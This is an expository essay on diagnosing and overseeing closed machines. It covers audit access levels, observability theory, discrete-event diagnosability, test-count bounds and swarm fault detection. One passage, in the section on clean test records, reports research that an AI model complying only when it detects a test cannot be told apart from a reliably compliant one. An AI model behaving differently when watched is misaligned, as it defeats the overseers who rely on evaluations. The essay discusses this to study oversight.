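# Diagnosing and overseeing a machine whose internal state is closed to other machines

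## What it means for one machine to be closed to another

A machine is closed to another when the other cannot read its internal state. Internal state means everything inside a system that shapes its next action, including its memory, its variables and, in a neural network, its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Robots and software agents often have to judge other machines, and in most cases those machines are closed to them. A robot in a swarm watches its neighbours for faults. A monitor, which is a program that watches another while it runs and raises alarms, follows the controller of a robot arm. An AI system auditing a language model sends it questions and reads the answers. Engineers still have to find faults in closed machines, and somebody still has to be responsible for what those machines do.

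A robot arm that fails to pick up a bowl is a small example of the difficulty. A trained neural network controls the arm, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm reaches for the bowl, but the gripper closes a little short of it. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, point out that an onlooker cannot tell from this whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or settled on the closing command too early. The two faults probably need different repairs. A controller that misjudges the bowl's position may need better camera views or more varied training scenes, while one that closes the gripper early has learned something wrong about timing.

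Diagnosis involves three tasks, and the bowl example shows how they differ. Detection means establishing that a system is faulty or misbehaving. An onlooker with a camera can do that here if it knows the task, since closing on air is a failure only if someone asked for the bowl. Localisation means establishing which system, part or step is at fault. The onlooker can partly do this, because it can see that the failure occurred when the gripper closed and not during the lift, but it cannot tell whether the fault is in the camera, the network or a slipping motor. Explanation means establishing why the fault occurred. Outside evidence is sometimes enough for this too. If a person had nudged the bowl as the gripper came down, the onlooker's camera would have recorded it. In the case that Ahmed and colleagues describe, however, the cause lies in what the controller computed, which a camera cannot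 record.

Unlike diagnosis, oversight requires authority as well as knowledge, because an overseer must be able to intervene in the system it monitors and hold someone responsible for it. When Ahmed and colleagues ran a physical arm, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which did not require knowing the cause. A neighbouring robot might correctly identify the cause but have no way to stop the arm.

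How much diagnosis an overseer needs depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on agents that hand work to other agents, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task. The task properties it lists include how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. An overseer can give a formal proof to an untrusted agent, because a program can check the proof. Making a financial trade or deleting a database calls for tighter control, because an outside check may detect a mistake too late to reverse the damage.

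### Levels of access

Closure comes in degrees. The table lists the levels of access an observer may have and what each would add in the case of the bowl.

| Access | What the observer gets | What it adds at the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Behaviour in whatever situations happen to arise | The gripper closed short |
| Querying | Responses to inputs of the observer's own choosing | Whether the miss recurs when the bowl or the light moves |
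| Reading commands or logs | Signals and records that a bystander does not see | Whether the network ordered the closure or a motor slipped |
| Reading activations or weights | The computation itself | Whether the network registered the bowl as within reach |
| Knowing how the makers built it | Training data, source code, documentation, earlier test results | Whether the training scenes ever had a bowl in that spot |

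Querying a machine gives an observer more than watching it does, because the observer picks the inputs. Black-box access usually means being able to query a system in this way and observe its outputs, and nothing more. The difference between watching and querying matters for audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules tell the auditor to use historical data from the tool's past use, and allow test data only where there are too few records for a statistically significant result. An auditor who uses only these records is watching the tool. To test it on invented candidates, the auditor needs at least query access, and the rules do not settle how the auditor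 is to get it.

White-box access means being able to read, and sometimes change, a system's code, weights or activations. (Weights are the numbers set during training, which then stay the same from one input to the next.) Cen and Alur compare a black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial views of the internals, such as some of the activations, or the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, under which an investigator can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. A company can therefore let outsiders study a model's internals without letting them take a copy.

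Commands and logs don't fit these categories well. The signals a controller sends to its motors are outputs from the controller's side, but a bystander sees only the arm. A monitor that reads those signals therefore gets more information than the bystander, even though it has no access to the controller's weights.

Casper and colleagues call knowledge of how developers built a system outside-the-box access, and treat it as a separate kind of access rather than the highest level. An investigator needs the model itself to run tests, and the training documents to check the data and method that produced it. The documents also don't fully determine how the model behaves. Cen and Alur note that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the starting weights and on settings the developers choose during training.

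The documents can show why a system behaves as it does. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of the feed's objectives gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Users could see for themselves that the feed was angrier, but the weighting that explained it was in the design.

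*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines the two kinds of access into three levels for outside evaluators. The lowest level pairs black-box access with minimal information, the middle level grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest level white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels should make it easier to state what an evaluator had. Real cases need not fit them, however, and an accident investigator may well have extensive design documents but no working copy of the machine.

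Full access to a machine's internals is not enough to understand it. In the controllers that Ahmed and colleagues studied, nearly every number in an activation is non-zero at nearly every step, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person could name, such as the gripper holding the bowl. The network represents far more quantities than one layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. The team built a method called MIND to separate the mixture, but its written notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failures by OpenVLA, an open-source robot controller. They attribute the shortfall to the limited set of concepts that MIND tracks, which is plausible because a mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well as the language model that wrote the notes.

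### Three observers

A machine can be open to one observer and closed to another. A peer, meaning another machine working alongside it, usually has the least access and the least time. A swarm robot sees its neighbour move and perhaps receives its broadcasts. A software agent that buys a service from another company's agent reads messages and results.

A machine's owner or developer is usually far better placed to inspect it than another machine is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, starts with singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent in a system and can act on all of them without asking anyone. That control doesn't extend to other organisations' agents. When agents from different organisations interact, the organisations may share an agreed set of rules, or, on the open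 internet, there may be no central authority. If an interaction between two companies' agents fails, each company can inspect only its own side.

The owner and the developer may also be different parties. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model, a harness, and a scaffold of tools and memory. The harness is the software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. A firm that builds a harness around a rented model can log every action the agent takes, but the weights stay with the company that trained the model, so the agent is only partly open to the firm.

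Outside investigators include regulators, hired auditors, accident boards and journalists. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Third-party auditors sometimes work without telling the organisation, and then have minimal access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers of the most capable AI models still decide how much access outsiders get, and often allow only black-box queries through a programming interface. The exceptions include pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in which government institutes in the United States and Britain had deeper access. Investigators can negotiate for more access, and legislators can require it, whereas a robot in a swarm has only the access its sensors and designers gave it.

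The description "black box" is incomplete unless we specify which observer the machine is closed to. A delivery robot may be closed to the robot behind it while streaming its logs to its manufacturer.

### Why machines stay closed to one another

One reason to keep a system closed is money. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and companies guard it. The law often supports them. For example, the risk assessment section of California's consumer privacy act expressly does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets. Another reason is privacy, since training data and stored memory can contain personal information, which European regulators may handle only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A third is security, because the more access people have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system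 or find a weakness that lets them break it.

These reasons apply more strongly to peers than to investigators. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a locked room, but a competitor's purchasing agent is much harder to trust because it arrives unannounced and may copy whatever it reads.

Some machines would be closed to each other even if nobody were hiding anything, because their designs do not match. Ahmed and colleagues had to train a separate decoding tool for each controller they studied, and one per stream for controllers with two internal streams. Without such a tool, a robot that received its neighbour's raw activations could not interpret them. Software agents have a simpler version of this problem. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in finance and supply chains found that agents built on different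 frameworks could not hand work to each other without custom code for each pairing.

The remedy the foundation promotes, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), makes opacity a design rule. Agents from different makers use this common standard to find one another and exchange tasks. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took in the project in August 2026, says more than 150 organisations support it. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle, under which agents work together using the skills each one publishes and the messages they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations."

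The wording does not require agents to share their internal state, but it does not forbid sharing either. In practice the effect is much the same as a ban, because the protocol is designed to work with agents that share none of it. Ghumare's guide to the first stable version, *A2A v1.0* (2026), says that a client does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a benefit because it helps protect private data and intellectual property. Testers gain an advantage too, which Cen and Alur claim for black-box audits in general. A test that looks only at inputs and outputs still works after the makers replace everything in between, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form.

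A client does receive an "agent card" listing the other agent's skills and how to reach it, then messages, a task with an identifier and a current state, and finally the product. Suppose a planning agent asks a route agent for a drive from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The planner sees the task pass from submitted to working to completed, and receives a route. If the route runs over a toll bridge, the planner can detect the error with a map. It can trace the error to the route agent, though that agent may have called on others without the planner seeing. But it cannot tell whether the route agent dropped the words about tolls or relied on an old list of toll roads, so it is in the same position as the onlooker with the bowl. If the task had failed outright, Google's specification would have allowed but not required the route agent to attach details of the error.

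The companies behind A2A are betting that agents can do business without access to each other's internal state. It is much less clear whether anyone can debug such agents, or hold their makers to account, without that access. The cases of the planner, the swarm robot and the auditor at the interface all raise the question of which tasks can be done with outside evidence alone: detecting a fault, locating it, explaining it or overseeing the machine.

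## Checking whether the question can be answered from outside

Some questions about a closed machine cannot be answered from outside, however many tests an overseer runs. The overseer can often find this out before testing by choosing two internal conditions it wants to tell apart and working out what it would observe in each under every permitted input. If the observations always match, the conditions are indistinguishable to any outside observer with those inputs and sensors, however sophisticated its analysis, because its record would be the same in both cases.

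The robot arm closed its gripper short of the bowl either because its controller misjudged the bowl's position or because it closed the gripper too early. If the controller places the bowl two centimetres to the left of its true position, an arm approaching from the left will close two centimetres short. An arm that closes early may do exactly the same, so an onlooker who only sees the arm approach from the left cannot tell which fault caused the miss. If the onlooker can also start the arm from the right, a controller with the wrong position will overshoot the bowl, while one that closes early will still fall short.

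This distinguishes only between the two candidates on the list. A controller that underestimates every distance would also fall short from both sides. The onlooker could tell that fault from early closing by slowing the arm down. Closing half a second early leaves the arm two centimetres short at four centimetres per second but only one centimetre short at half that speed, whereas the shortfall from a misjudged distance stays the same.

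The check requires some knowledge of the machine's design, because the overseer has to predict what each condition would produce. Mathematicians and control engineers have turned the check into a calculation for machines simple enough to describe exactly.

### Experiments on sealed machines

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied the problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and each state has an output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and observe the outputs but cannot see the internal state.

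Suppose an experimenter has a machine's full design and wants to know which of two states the machine started in. Moore showed that if the machine has n states and some sequence of inputs can separate the two, then a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs can. For a machine with a hundred states, an experimenter who finds no difference with any sequence of up to 99 inputs can stop looking, because longer sequences won't reveal one either.

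Picking out the starting state from several candidates is harder, because a test can destroy the evidence. Moore described a machine in which an experimenter can tell any two states apart, but no single run always reveals which state the machine started in. For example, a device with two buttons might start in condition A, B or C. The red button lights a lamp only from C, the blue button lights it only from A, and either button then resets the device. If the experimenter presses red and the lamp stays dark, the device was in A or B, and the reset has erased the difference. If the experimenter presses blue first and the lamp stays dark, the same happens with B and C.

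An experimenter with two copies of the device in the same state could answer the question by pressing a different button on each. This is often possible with software, because an investigator can save a program's state and run the program again from there. With a robot that has already driven on, the investigator usually has only one run.

An experimenter who doesn't have the design cannot identify a machine by testing alone if nothing limits how many states it has. Moore showed that after any finite set of tests, other machines would have given the same answers yet behave differently under some further test. If the experimenter knows a limit, and the machine can always get from any state to any other, some finite experiment is enough to predict its future behaviour, but that experiment may be far too long to run.

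Even a machine with few states can take a long time to test from outside, as a combination lock shows. The example goes back to Moore's paper. A lock that opens on one six-digit code needs only seven states: one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to five, and one for being open. But there are 1,000,000 possible codes, and a tester may have to try them all, which takes eleven and a half days at one code per second. Each further digit adds one state to the lock and multiplies the number of codes by ten, so trying every code on a twelve-digit lock would take more than 30,000 years.

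If the lock responds to the last six digits typed, the tester can save key presses by overlapping the codes, so that the end of one is the beginning of the next. This covers all million codes in 1,000,005 key presses instead of six million, but an extra digit still multiplies the work by about ten. A program with one hidden behaviour can have the same structure as the lock, in which case passing nearly every test is no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

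A small leak of information from inside can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, the tester needs at most ten tries per digit, or 60 in all, instead of up to a million. It still cannot read the code or open the casing.

Conversely, an interface can hide a difference that a fuller output would show. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes an early definition that simplified machines like Moore's into black boxes that output only yes or no. It then discusses two machines from the computer scientist Robin Milner. An experimenter cannot tell them apart because they show only whether a sequence of inputs belongs to a given set. On this account, the limit comes from the interface, and a richer one might remove it. A hiring tool that returns only "pass" or "fail" has a similar limit. With a pass mark of 50, an auditor sees the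 same result for scores of 65 and 95, and a bias that takes ten points off some candidates changes the result only for those just above the mark.

### Recovering hidden quantities from measurements

Many machines have quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed, temperature or charge, so their states can't be listed one by one. The engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman presented a theory for such machines in his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He defined a system's state as the smallest collection of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. Its outputs are the quantities an observer can measure directly, such as a car's speed or position. Kalman used the term "observability" for whether the outputs reveal the state. The IEEE, an engineering association, defines a system as observable if "every distinct initial state produces a distinguishable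 output trajectory."

In a linear system, each quantity at the next step is a fixed weighted sum of the present quantities, plus the effect of any input. Write the state as a list of n numbers, x. Leaving inputs aside, the next state is Ax and the measurement is Cx, where A and C are tables of fixed weights. The measurements at successive steps then depend on the starting state through C, CA, CA² and so on. The observer stacks these up to the n-th:

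$$O = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

The system is observable exactly when this stack has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. The Rutgers University lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* relate this test to solving simultaneous equations, where finding n unknowns requires n independent equations.

A cart on a straight track makes a good example. Its state is its position and velocity, and at each step its position grows by its velocity while the velocity stays constant:

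$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the observer measures position, then C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the observer can recover both position and velocity. For example, readings of 3 metres and then 5 metres, one second apart, mean that the cart started at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres per second. If the observer measures velocity instead, C and CA are both (0, 1), so the rank is 1. The observer can't recover the starting position, because the speedometer gives the same readings whether the cart started at 3 metres or at 300.

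Pushing the cart does not make the readings from the two starting points differ, because a known push changes the velocity by the same amount wherever the cart stands. Known inputs do not help with any linear system whose design the observer knows, because the observer can calculate their effect and subtract it. The robot arm was different because starting it from the other side changed how each fault showed.

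The rank test also matters for locating a fault. Kalman considered two identical components whose outputs add up to a single measured output, and showed that no input could control both independently. Such components are also hard for an observer to tell apart. Suppose two tanks each lose half their water every minute and a gauge shows only the total. Readings of 10, 5 and 2.5 litres could mean that all the water started in one tank or that each tank started with five litres. If the second tank instead keeps 80 per cent of its water each minute, readings of 10 and then 6.5 litres can only mean that each tank started with five. It is therefore hard to find out which part is at fault when identical parts share one gauge. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that an unobservable system has patterns of behaviour that its available outputs cannot reveal.

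An engineer can check whether a particular fault can be identified from outside by adding it to the state. If the cart's position sensor may have a constant error, the unknowns become position, velocity and sensor error, and the successive rows are (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The first and third columns are the same, so the rank is 2 when it should be 3. The observer can still work out the velocity, but it cannot distinguish a cart at 5 metres with an accurate sensor from a cart at 3 metres whose sensor reads 2 metres too high. Seeing the cart pass one landmark would be enough to tell these cases apart.

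Passing the rank test does not guarantee a good estimate. If each position reading may be wrong by up to a metre, a velocity calculated from two readings taken one second apart can be wrong by up to 2 metres per second. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces the maximum error to 0.2 metres per second, provided the velocity is constant.

Sampling at fixed intervals can also hide a system's motion. In one of Kalman's examples, a system given a sharp push responds as sin t − ½ sin 2t. Its output swings between about 1.3 and −1.3, but an observer who reads it every 2π (about 6.3) seconds gets zero every time. Kalman used the example to show that the system is no longer controllable when sampled at that interval. For the same reason, a monitor should probably poll a machine at varying intervals.

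So far we have assumed that the observer knows the machine's design and lacks only its present state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked what an observer can learn about the design itself. He proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that the inputs can affect and the outputs can reveal. A component outside that part could fail or be missing without changing the result of any outside test. If a system's rules stay constant over time, all the smallest models that reproduce its responses are equivalent, but they may use different variables for its internal state. An outsider can therefore build a replica that predicts the machine's responses perfectly and still not know which of its variables correspond to which physical parts. Such a replica is often enough to detect a fault, but it is a poor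 basis for explaining the fault.

Kalman also found that when a system's rules change over time, two models can produce the same responses to test pulses even though one is stable and the other is not. He wrote that nothing was known in this context about nonlinear systems. Theorists have made progress since 1963, but the simple rank test does not apply directly to the neural networks that now control many robots, because they are nonlinear.

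### Faults that become certain with time

A monitor looking for a fault usually needs to determine only whether the fault has happened, not the machine's whole state, and it can wait a little for the answer. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) makes this precise. A discrete-event system is one that can be described by a sequence of events, such as commands, sensor readings and breakdowns. The monitor observes some kinds of event and misses others, including the faults.

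A fault is diagnosable if there is a fixed number N such that, after any N events following the fault, every possible history that fits the monitor's record contains the fault. If even one history without the fault fits the record, the monitor can't be certain that the fault occurred. The bound must hold for every possible course of events, so a fault that is usually detected but could stay hidden indefinitely is not diagnosable.

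For example, a controller might alternately open and close a valve while a pump runs constantly behind it. The valve can jam shut. A monitor that receives only the commands records "open, close, open, close" whether or not the valve has jammed, so it can never detect the fault. Suppose a flow sensor after the valve also reports to the monitor once after each command. A healthy valve then gives "open, flow, close, no flow" repeatedly. If the valve jams just after closing, the monitor records "no flow, open, no flow". A healthy valve never gives "no flow" right after "open", so the fault is certain within three events of the jam.

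| Record after the valve has closed | Healthy valve | Jammed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | open, close, open | open, close, open |
| Commands and flow sensor | no flow, open, flow | no flow, open, no flow |

The result depends on what else can go wrong. If the pump can also fail, that too produces "open, no flow", so the monitor can detect a fault but not whether it is in the valve or the pump. A pressure gauge between the two would distinguish these faults, because a working pump pushing against a jammed valve keeps the pressure high, while a failed pump lets it fall. Neither sensor can detect a valve that jams and frees itself before the next opening.

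To run the check on a larger system, Sampath and colleagues build a program called a diagnoser. After each observed event, it lists every state the system could be in and whether a fault would have occurred on the way there. The engineer then looks for a loop in which a faulty system and a healthy one could keep producing the same record forever. If there is one, the fault is not diagnosable. In the worst case, the diagnoser's size grows exponentially with the number of states in the model.

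*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) proposed the approach for detecting and isolating failures in large, complex systems. Someone must first write the model, and the guarantee covers only the faults in it. If the model leaves out a leaking pipe, the diagnoser may report the leak as a definite valve fault.

### What a clean test record supports

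For many machines nobody can write such a model, and the tester falls back on counting failures. Suppose a machine has a true failure rate p and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

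The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a machine passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A machine that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

A fleet of delivery robots that makes 1,000 trips a day could pass 3,000 trials without a failure and still fail about once a day. A single failure in those trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to roughly 1 in 630. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the tester needs about three million clean trials.

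Testers can easily overestimate how many of their trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 scenes repeated a hundred times each, and the machine does the same thing every time a scene is repeated, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is close to 1 in 10.

The bound also fails if real use differs from testing. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place at night, those 30 clean trials rule out only night-time failure rates above about 1 in 10. A robot that later makes half its trips at night could therefore still fail on about one in every 20 real trips. The combination lock is a more extreme case. A tester who enters 3,000 random codes without opening it can correctly conclude that random codes open it less than once in 1,000 tries, but a person who knows the code opens it every time.

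More trials of the same kind do not help if the machine can distinguish tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that no finite amount of behavioural evidence can then separate an AI model that always complies from one that complies only when tested. The two models are indistinguishable in Moore's sense as long as the tester can offer only inputs that look like tests.

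### Adding a sensor, an input or a known design

An outsider that fails the check needs only one observation that would differ between the two conditions, and there are easier ways to get it than gaining full access to the machine's internals.

Adding another sensor often works, as the flow sensor did for the valve, but only if it measures something new. A second speedometer on the cart would leave the rank at 1. It could expose a fault in the first, since their readings would disagree, but it would give no information about the cart's position. Before buying a sensor, an engineer can add its row to the stack, or its events to the model, and see whether the answer changes.

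Another permitted input can help if the machine reacts to it differently under the two conditions. If the valve's controller keeps the valve shut for weeks, a flow sensor will report "no flow" whether or not the valve has jammed. A monitor allowed to order a brief opening could find out at once. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) proposes designing the controller and the diagnostic system together, because engineers often design them separately and this can significantly affect whether faults are diagnosable. Opening a valve also releases whatever is behind it, so an overseer may reasonably refuse some tests and accept that a fault will stay hidden for longer.

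A tester that knows the design can rule out one of the two conditions before any test. If it learns that the lock's owner used a date from the past hundred years, written as six digits, about 36,500 of the million codes remain. If it has the source code of a simple program and can confirm that this code is the one running, it may be able to show that there is no hidden branch. The tester can establish less about a neural network from design documents, for the reason Cen and Alur gave.

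Sometimes one known fact is enough to make the question answerable from outside. If the cart always starts from a dock at zero, the observer can add up the speedometer readings to calculate its position without a position sensor. Errors also add up, and a speedometer that reads one centimetre per second too high puts the estimate 36 metres out after an hour. The observer would therefore want a switch on the track that resets the estimate whenever the cart passes.

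## Detecting a fault in another robot by watching it move

A robot swarm is a group of many fairly simple robots with no central controller. Each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours. To judge whether a neighbour is faulty, a robot can measure the neighbour's distance and direction several times a second, and it may know something about how the neighbour should behave. It can't read the neighbour's memory or fit it with a new sensor.

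A robot that has only partly failed can disrupt a whole swarm, as Millard (2016) points out in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*. Engineers long assumed that swarms hardly needed fault detection because the healthy robots could carry on without the broken ones, which is roughly true when robots fail completely. Suppose ten robots travel together towards a lamp, each staying close to the others while avoiding collisions. If one robot loses all power, it stops transmitting and the others steer around it. If only its wheels fail, it keeps signalling that it is part of the group, and the others keep turning back to stay with it. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, also notes that the disruption is particularly serious when a partly failed robot can still communicate.

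Adding more robots does not solve the problem, and Millard reports that it may even make a swarm less reliable. If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of partly failing within an hour, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent in a swarm of ten and about 63 per cent in a swarm of a hundred.

Some partial failures are harmless. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated robots that could sense only what was ahead of them. Because these robots did not turn back towards neighbours behind them, they kept moving towards the beacon and sometimes brought the whole swarm there sooner.

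A robot can detect some of its own faults, but it can't report them if its radio has failed or its software has frozen. In those cases, neighbouring robots have to detect the fault.

### Missed flashes

Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo presented the simplest method in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (2009). Each robot flashes a light at regular intervals and adjusts its timing until it flashes together with its neighbours. An observer needs to know only this rhythm. If a robot fails to flash when it should, its neighbours treat it as broken, and working robots can then remove it. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis list the method among the few demonstrated on real robots by 2017, but add that it dealt only with complete failures.

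A flash shows that the battery, the light and the program controlling it still work. A robot with a dead motor can keep flashing, so the method misses the partial failures that do the most damage. To detect those, the observer has to watch how its neighbour moves.

### Behaviour unlike the group's

A robot that doesn't know what its neighbour should be doing can compare the neighbour's behaviour with that of the rest of the group. Tarapore and colleagues tested this in 2017 on 20 simulated e-pucks (two-wheeled robots 7.5 centimetres across) in a square arena three metres wide.

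Each observer reduces a neighbour's behaviour to six yes-or-no answers. The first two record whether, for most of the past ten seconds, the neighbour had another robot within 15 centimetres and whether it had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away. The third records whether it travelled more than 15 per cent of the distance it could have covered at full speed. The other three record whether, more than 5 per cent of the time, it changes direction while moving, first overall, then with other robots nearby, then with none nearby.

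To answer the questions about turning, the observer also needs data from the watched robot. The robot transmits a measurement of how sharply its heading is changing, and the observer multiplies this by the distance it has seen the robot travel. A robot that is stuck with its wheels slipping therefore does not count as turning.

The swarm then reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. Neighbouring robots exchange their answers and take a majority vote on each one.
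2. Each robot sorts the resulting patterns into normal and abnormal with an algorithm modelled on the immune system. For every pattern it simulates a population of cells that attack and another that restrains the attackers. The restraining cells win for patterns that many robots show, and the attackers win for rare ones.
3. A robot considers a neighbour abnormal only if the neighbour's pattern came out as abnormal in most of the last 90 readings, which take nine seconds.
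4. Nearby robots vote during the tenth second, and a verdict with more than five votes spreads through the swarm.

In each detection test, one of the 20 robots had a fault. When all the robots performed the same simple behaviour, such as flocking or gathering together, the swarm identified the faulty robot for an average of 89 per cent of the time across three motor faults, including a dead motor, and two kinds of proximity sensor fault. The figure was 55 per cent when the proximity sensors always read zero, partly because healthy neighbours moved out of the faulty robot's way, which hid the fault. It was 32 per cent when the sensor that measures the distance and direction to other robots gave wrong readings. The swarm identified this last fault only 1 per cent of the time when foraging for resources, because the robots did not use that sensor while searching or returning to the nest.

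In fault-free tests, the swarm correctly treated healthy robots as normal 97 to 99 per cent of the time. False alarms can still make up a large share of all alarms, because most robots are healthy. In foraging, a healthy robot was under suspicion about 2 per cent of the time, so 19 healthy robots would produce an average of 0.38 false alarms at any moment. For six of the seven faults, the swarm detected the faulty robot about 84 per cent of the time, which adds an average of 0.84 correct alarms. If both rates hold in the same swarm, roughly three in ten suspected robots are healthy.

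In some of the false alarms, the swarm flagged healthy robots that had started far from the others. In two flocking runs, between one and five such robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock, which the rest had formed within 30 seconds. These robots were behaving abnormally, as Tarapore and colleagues point out, but only because of where they had started.

The method can adapt when the whole group changes its behaviour. When the robots switched from one task to another, false alarms stayed at about 1 per cent or less. They rose temporarily to 3 per cent after the experimenters removed the resource the robots were collecting. This adaptability is a weakness when most of the group develops the same fault. If dust slows 15 of 20 robots, the five clean ones are the unusual ones.

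Gradual wear makes this more likely, because all the robots wear at the same time. In O'Keeffe's simulation, the best time to repair a robot was when a part had fallen to about 75 per cent of its original condition. A wheel in that state still turns about 93 per cent as fast as a new one, while random noise typically changes its speed by 5 per cent. An observer would struggle to detect this difference even when comparing the robot with a perfect one, let alone with a group whose normal speed is also falling.

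### A simulation running the neighbour's own controller

An observer that has a copy of its neighbour's program can work out what a healthy neighbour would do, whatever the rest of the group is doing. Millard, Timmis and Winfield tried this in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2014) with a single real e-puck robot in a circular arena 80 centimetres across. A motion-capture system tracked it in place of an observing neighbour.

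The observer notes the robot's position and heading, then starts a simulated robot from the same place with a copy of the real controller. It runs the simulation 100 times with random noise, faster than real time, and averages the predicted end positions. After a set period, it measures how far the real robot is from that average. This distance is called the residual, and a large one suggests a fault. The observer then restarts the simulation from the robot's new position.

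The copied controller helps because the right movement depends on the circumstances. A robot may stand still because a motor has failed or because it has a good reason to stop. An observer that only measures speed can't tell which, but the copied controller would stop only in the second case.

Millard and colleagues chose a controller with no memory because an observer that sees a robot at one instant can't tell what it has stored, and so wouldn't know which internal state to start the copy in. Most useful controllers have a memory, and an observer would have to infer its contents from the robot's earlier behaviour.

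For a worked example, take a robot that drives straight ahead at 26 millimetres per second, as the real e-puck did. Suppose that its wheels are 53 millimetres apart and the left one turns 10 per cent too slowly. After ten seconds on open floor, the simulation predicts that the robot will be 260 millimetres ahead of its starting point. The real robot has curved to the left, and is 237.2 millimetres ahead and 59.4 millimetres to the side. The residual is

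$$\sqrt{(260-237.2)^2 + 59.4^2} \approx 64 \text{ mm}.$$

The best threshold in the experiment was 57 millimetres, so the observer would suspect a fault.

A healthy robot can produce an equally large residual near a wall. The simulator models the robot's infrared wall sensors only crudely, so it may predict the wrong turn. Suppose the robot meets a wall after five seconds, and the real and simulated robots then drive off in directions 30 degrees apart. The table compares the two cases.

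| Length of prediction | Residual with a slow left wheel on open floor | Residual of a healthy robot that meets a wall after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 mm | 0 mm |
| 10 seconds | 64 mm | 67 mm |
| 15 seconds | 140 mm | 135 mm |

With a threshold of 57 millimetres, the five-second prediction misses the fault and the longer ones flag both robots. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because the two robots' residuals are almost the same size. However, the residual from the slow wheel lasts longer. It is large in every period on open floor, whereas the healthy robot's residual drops once it has left the wall.

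The observer can use this difference by averaging several periods. If a healthy robot normally has a residual of 5 millimetres and the observer averages three ten-second periods, one encounter with the wall gives (5 + 67 + 5) / 3, or about 26 millimetres, which is too low to raise an alarm. The slow wheel gives averages of 25, 44 and then 64 millimetres, so the alarm comes 30 seconds after the fault begins instead of ten. A fault that lasted only 20 seconds would not raise an alarm.

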